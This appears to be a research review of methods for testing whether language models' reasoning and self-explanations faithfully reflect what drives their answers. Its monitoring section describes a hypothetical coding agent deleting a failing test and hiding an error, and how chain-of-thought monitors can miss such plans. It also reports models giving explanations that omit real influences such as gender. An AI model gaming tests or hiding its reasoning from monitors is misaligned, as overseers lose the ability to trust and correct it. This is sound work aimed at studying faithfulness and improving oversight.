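A step that repeats a numerical result should score about 0.5 if the model uses it, so repetition of earlier numbers probably doesn't explain most of the scores below 0.005. This makes the True Thinking Score more informative than single deletions, but steps can score near zero for several reasons besides being decorative.

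A model may be able to answer without its written reasoning. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Altering the check had almost no effect on the model's confidence, even when the earlier steps were also altered. The model may have ignored the check, or it may have been able to simplify such a short expression directly from the question, which the test leaves unchanged.

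Repeated statements without numbers are another problem. Zhao and colleagues delete a step if it contains no numbers, but they alter only the numbers in earlier steps. Suppose a model writes "the triangle is right-angled" twice and needs this fact for its answer. Deleting the second statement has no effect in either test because the first always remains, so the second scores 0, like a step the model never used.

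For everyday questions with few numbers, GPT-5 rewrote each step with a subtle error, such as replacing "bookstores" with "train stations". Most steps again had low scores. This extends the method beyond mathematics, but the result depends on how misleading each rewritten step is.

Some checks seem to be decorative. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which a model followed errors in earlier steps and ignored its own correct check. Redundancy can't explain these cases, because the check contradicted the earlier steps. When they adjusted the model's internal activations to make it engage with the check, it reached the correct answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

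Evidence outside mathematics is much scarcer. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) found only one study in medicine that altered a model's reasoning to test whether the reasoning affected the answer, and that study used multiple-choice questions.

### Finding a smaller set of steps

Removing steps cumulatively handles redundancy better, because it eventually removes every copy of the same information. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) did this for five models on mathematical problems in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They kept only problems that the model usually got wrong without reasoning, which rules out answers from the question alone. They also removed steps that stated the answer or were enough on their own for the model to reach it, and discarded everything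 after the point where the model could already answer.

They then removed further steps one by one, keeping each removal only if the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five and the shortened reasoning remained plausible text for that model. Their best method for choosing the order left between 18% and 31% of the steps on average. The rest could all be removed together, which is a much stronger result than showing that each could be removed alone.

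Removing steps in random order left only slightly more, between 22% and 33%. The published comparison covers only the number of surviving steps. It would be useful to also compare which steps survive across several random orders, because a step the model can't do without would survive every time, while either of two interchangeable steps would survive in only some orders.

### Consequences for monitoring

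Some developers read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch unsafe behaviour. Zhao and colleagues argue that decorative steps make this monitoring less reliable, because the reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Their argument is a good reason not to treat every step as a cause of the answer, but it isn't a good reason to skip the low-scoring steps.

Suppose a coding agent writes "I will delete the failing test" in two places and then deletes it. If either statement is enough to produce the action, removing one at a time leaves the action unchanged, so both seem to have no effect even though the plan mattered. Even a statement that had no effect on the action could let a monitor predict what the agent was about to do.

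Nikankin and colleagues suggest that their small set of steps may be a better target for monitoring than the full reasoning. The set could help a human reader decide where to start, but reading nothing else would be risky. Their search keeps only what the model needs for a correct mathematical answer. A similar search applied to an agent's work could discard a remark about hiding an error if the final output didn't depend on that remark. It would also tend to keep only one of several statements of the same plan.

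Repetition can help a monitor. If a monitor detects each mention of a harmful plan with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it detects at least one of two mentions with probability 0.84. Training models to leave out redundant steps saves computation but can give the monitor fewer chances to detect such a plan.

It also helps to distinguish wasted reasoning from undisclosed reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) maps which earlier steps logically support each later one. It then separately measures how much the model relies on steps outside this stated support, and how much of its reliance goes into steps that never lead to the answer. Only reliance outside the stated support counts as unfaithful. A detour that the model openly follows is inefficient but faithful, and a short, tidy argument whose conclusion depends on something unstated is a greater concern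 for monitoring.

To check whether a claim in the reasoning affected the answer, a monitor should find every statement of it, including rewordings and later steps that contain its result, and change them all together. In the muffin example, the monitor would change 48 in all three steps and update the totals to match. If the model still answers 53, redundant text is no longer a plausible explanation, and the model must have worked out the answer from the question or corrected the altered steps.

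## Tests that do not rest on deleting the cited words

A language model can explain a decision in sentences instead of highlighting words. If it writes that a comment is abusive because the author attacks another editor, a researcher may find no particular words to delete that correspond to this reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that deleting cited words is an unsuitable test for explanations that models write about their own decisions. Other tests add words, change facts, erase knowledge from the model or remove what the explanation leaves out. Redundancy can still mislead most of these tests, but in different ways.

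### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, build on a test that Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Ask a model to classify a text and explain its answer.
2. Insert a random adjective or adverb into the text and ask again in a fresh conversation.
3. Record whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

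In one example, a text describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building. The task for Qwen2.5-72B was to determine whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning the text doesn't settle the question. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to "yes, it follows". Its new explanation failed the test because it mentioned only the sweeping and not the word "greyish".

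The 2023 version counted only how many of the influential words the explanations mentioned, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of inserted words that had no effect, and measure the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

This correlation depends on the length of the explanations. Random words rarely change an answer (1.4% did for Qwen2.5-72B on one dataset), so a long explanation mentions many words that had no effect. The next table applies the paper's formula to made-up rates.

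| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Correlation if 2% of words are influential | Correlation if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Comprehensive | 95% | 50% | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The gap between the two rates is 45 points in both rows, but the concise explanations score twice as high when influential words are rare. Qwen2.5-72B also scored higher when the researchers told it to be concise. To compute their alternative metric, F-AUROC, they ask the model for explanations of several lengths, plot the two rates for each length and take the area under the outline of the points. F-AUROC runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 and doesn't depend on how many inserted words are influential. The two rows above together would give 0.83.

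Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Within each model family, larger models had higher F-AUROC, and all the metrics rose with accuracy. However, the datasets cover common-sense questions, where the most plausible-sounding reason is often the one that works, so a capable model could score well just by giving plausible reasons. Siegel and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to cases where a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

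They also acknowledge that the test misses redundant reasons. Suppose a comment contains insult A, the researcher inserts insult B, and either insult alone is enough for the classifier to assign a probability of 0.95. The probability stays at 0.95 after the insertion, so the test counts B as having no effect. An explanation that mentions both insults then loses credit for mentioning B, although it is more complete than one that mentions only A.

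### Changing whole concepts

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Large Language Model Explanations* (Matton, Ness and colleagues) compares the concepts that influenced an answer with those that the explanations imply were influential. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) recounts one of its examples, in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, the model chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often attributed the choice to age and skills but never to gender.

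Changing a concept alters every mention of it at once, including pronouns, so repeated mentions can't hide its influence. But if two concepts are each enough for the answer, changing only one can leave the answer the same, and the test can miss that concept's influence.

Researchers can also ask the model to propose the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to name changes that would reverse their own decisions, and larger models succeeded more often. Prompts that guided them with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to what people had highlighted, but less likely to change the decision. Redundancy makes this test stricter because, if either of two insults is enough for the decision, the model has to find and remove both.

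### Predicting what an edit will do

A faithful explanation should help someone predict how the model will answer related questions, a property researchers call simulatability. But *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that people may ignore the explanation and predict the answer from their knowledge of the world.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reduces this problem by having another model predict the answers both with and without the explanation. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

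- Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25. The paper found that explanations carried useful predictive information for every model it evaluated.

A written explanation can state that evidence is redundant, which a highlighted rationale can't. For example, "either insult would have been enough" correctly predicts that removing one insult leaves the model's answer unchanged and that removing both changes it. A test of this explanation has to include removing both insults. If it only removes one at a time, the false explanation "the insults made no difference" predicts the results equally well.

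*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for suitable edits. Its system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that generates random numbers. When CHIVE renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

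Karvonen and colleagues then gave a separate model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read the tested model's internal activations did not improve these predictions. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never described one as the cause of the other.

### Self-consistent sufficiency

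*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends sufficiency from highlighted words to explanations in any form. An explanation is sufficient if the model gives the same output for every input that could have that explanation.

Suppose a model flags a card payment as fraud because the amount was high and the location was far from the cardholder's home. The test, as Nguyen and colleagues set it out in their slides, has four steps:

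1. Record the model's output for the original input.
2. Ask it for an explanation.
3. Have the same model write alternative inputs that fit the explanation, such as other large payments far from home.
4. Run the model on these inputs and compare its outputs with the original one.

If it flags only some of the alternative payments, the explanation left out something that affected the decision.

The paper proves that the result depends on which alternatives are possible. For the classifier that needs both insults, the explanation "the comment contains insult A" is sufficient if comments with A always contain B too, but not if A often appears alone. Nguyen and colleagues take the alternatives from the model itself, so that the test measures whether the explanation is sufficient given the inputs the model treats as possible. They call this self-consistent sufficiency.

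They found that models' explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models had chosen the alternatives themselves. The scores were only weakly related to model size or accuracy. This is consistent with the improvement with size that Siegel and colleagues found, because an explanation can mention an influential word and still leave out other information the answer depends on.

A low score could also mean that the model is bad at writing inputs that fit its explanation. Explanations that aren't useful can still score well. "The comment is abusive" probably would, since the model would write abusive comments and then classify them as abusive.

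As with ordinary sufficiency, redundancy doesn't lower the score. If either insult alone is enough, an explanation that cites only insult A is sufficient, and the test would not show that insult B was also enough.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a step, or altering its numbers to compute the True Thinking Score, changes only the text. If the step is "copper conducts electricity", that fact is still stored in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and the model can use it without the sentence. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to erase the step's content from the parameters.

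One test splits the model's written reasoning into sentences and trains a copy of the model to make one sentence less likely. The training targets only content words, such as nouns and numbers, so that the copy forgets the information but can still write out reasoning. The copy then answers the original question without writing any reasoning. The reasoning counts as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer.

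This acts on the copy in memory that editing the text leaves in place. Asking for an immediate answer also removes the copies in the rest of the reasoning, so the information can come only from the question.

The table compares how often the answer changed after unlearning and after inserting a mistake into the written reasoning, one of the tests from Lanham and colleagues. It covers school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and general questions that need several facts (StrategyQA).

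| Model | Science, unlearning | Science, mistake | StrategyQA, unlearning | StrategyQA, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40% | 16% | 31% | 32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 64% | 31% | 71% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 32% | 48% | 30% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% | 28% | 22% | 50% |

Across four datasets, unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some changes could come from accidental damage to the model. For LLaMA-3-8B on the science questions, unlearning a step changed 1.7% of the answers to other questions. With about five steps per chain, independent accidents at that rate would change the answer in roughly 8% of cases. The observed rate was 40%, so damage probably doesn't explain most of the changes.

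Tutek and colleagues also found that answers changed more often when unlearning was more effective, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as evidence that the reasoning is generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

Redundancy can still preserve the answer because the researchers unlearn only one step at a time. If a model has learned two independent facts, each enough for the answer, it can still use one after the other is unlearned. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. Unlearning both steps together would be a natural extension.

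The test also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning, which excludes many of the cases where that reasoning matters most. It uses language tasks partly because factual knowledge is easier to unlearn than arithmetic.

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues distinguish two faults. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that didn't. Their "removal wrapper" corrects incomplete explanations by changing the answer to fit the explanation:

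1. Ask the model for an answer and an explanation.
2. Have a helper model list the concepts in the question and identify those the explanation doesn't credit.
3. Remove the uncredited concepts from the question.
4. Ask the model again in a new conversation, and use the new answer and explanation.

In the nursing example, the wrapper would remove the candidates' genders, so gender could no longer affect the choice. The wrapper can't correct a false citation, though. If the explanation cites age but age had no influence, age stays in the question and the model can cite it again.

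Luo and colleagues first tested the wrapper on questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. With the wrapper, the correlation between each concept's influence and how often the explanations credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The simulatability gain, which is negative when explanations make predictions worse, went from negative to positive for both models.

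The results were less clear on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B but only from 0.780 to 0.786 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Qwen3.5-9B credited different concepts each time it answered, so the information the wrapper removed also varied. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the number of influential but uncredited concepts fell from 12 to 6.

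Removing a hint or a candidate's gender usually does no harm, but an uncredited concept can be legitimate evidence. Suppose a model flags the comment with two insults and credits only insult A. If either insult is enough, the wrapper removes insult B and the model still flags the comment. The explanation is complete for the shortened comment, but it would mislead an author who wants to fix the original. If the model needs both insults, removing B makes it accept an abusive comment. Luo and colleagues note that their method treats concepts as independent, although removing one can change what the rest of the text means.

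### Checking a model's top three reasons

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the US bank BNY test explanations that a company's staff might use to monitor an AI system. In one task, a model uses 18 facts about a client to match them with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rates the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt (an effort to get around a model's safety rules). The model also ranks the three factors that most influenced its decision.

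The researchers used 100 made-up clients and 100 made-up prompts, and gave every factor two scores, each based on three new answers:

- Necessity = the share of answers that change when only this factor changes
- Sufficiency = the share of answers that stay the same when this factor remains and the other factors are gone

The necessity test replaced a client's details with very different ones, such as a low income for a high one, but deleted the risky passages from prompts. The sufficiency test kept the list of advisors or the ordinary request in place.

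| Average result | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An uncited factor had higher necessity than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor had higher sufficiency than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Four of the paper's eight models are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. In the advisor task, the share of explanations that omitted a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% with the most reasoning. The order of the cited factors did not improve consistently.

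The rankings contain some information, but they do not reliably list the three most influential factors, even though the models were prompted to consider whether changing each factor would change the outcome and whether that factor alone would determine it.

The 57.6% makes the explanations look worse than they are, though. It comes from comparing the best of 15 uncited factors with the worst of three cited ones, and with only three answers per score, some factors will score higher by luck. On average, the three cited factors had a necessity of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 of the three highest-scoring uncited factors. The researchers picked those uncited factors for their high scores, so this is a respectable result for the models.

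The necessity scores for prompts also include some noise. Replacing a risky passage with another example of the same risk still changed the rating about 31% to 33% of the time, counting any change, even from 4 to 5.

Redundancy affects necessity just as it affects comprehensiveness. If each of two passages would earn a 5 on its own, both have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, even if the model was right to cite them. Comparing necessity with sufficiency shows that factors overlap, but not which ones can replace each other, because the researchers changed either one factor or all the others.

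### Which claim each test can support

| Test | Claim that a good result supports | Effect of redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting words | Explanations tend to mention added words that change the answer | An added reason that duplicates an existing one seems to have no effect |
| Changing concepts | Explanations credit the concepts that change the answer when altered alone | Two concepts that are each enough can hide each other |
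| Asking the model for an edit | The model can name a change that reverses its decision | An edit that misses one copy of the evidence fails |
| Predicting the effect of edits | The explanation helps predict how the model responds to edits like those tested | Single edits can't separate "either is enough" from "neither matters" |
| Self-consistent sufficiency | The explanation fixes the answer across inputs that the model considers compatible with it | The score stays high, but other sufficient reasons remain hidden |
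| Unlearning a step | The model's immediate answer depended on knowledge in that step | Another line of reasoning can preserve the answer |
| Removing uncredited concepts | The new answer does not depend on the concepts removed | Uncredited copies disappear, so their role in the original answer remains unknown |
| Scoring necessity and sufficiency | Changing a cited factor changes the answer, or keeping it preserves the answer | Redundant factors score low on necessity and high on sufficiency |
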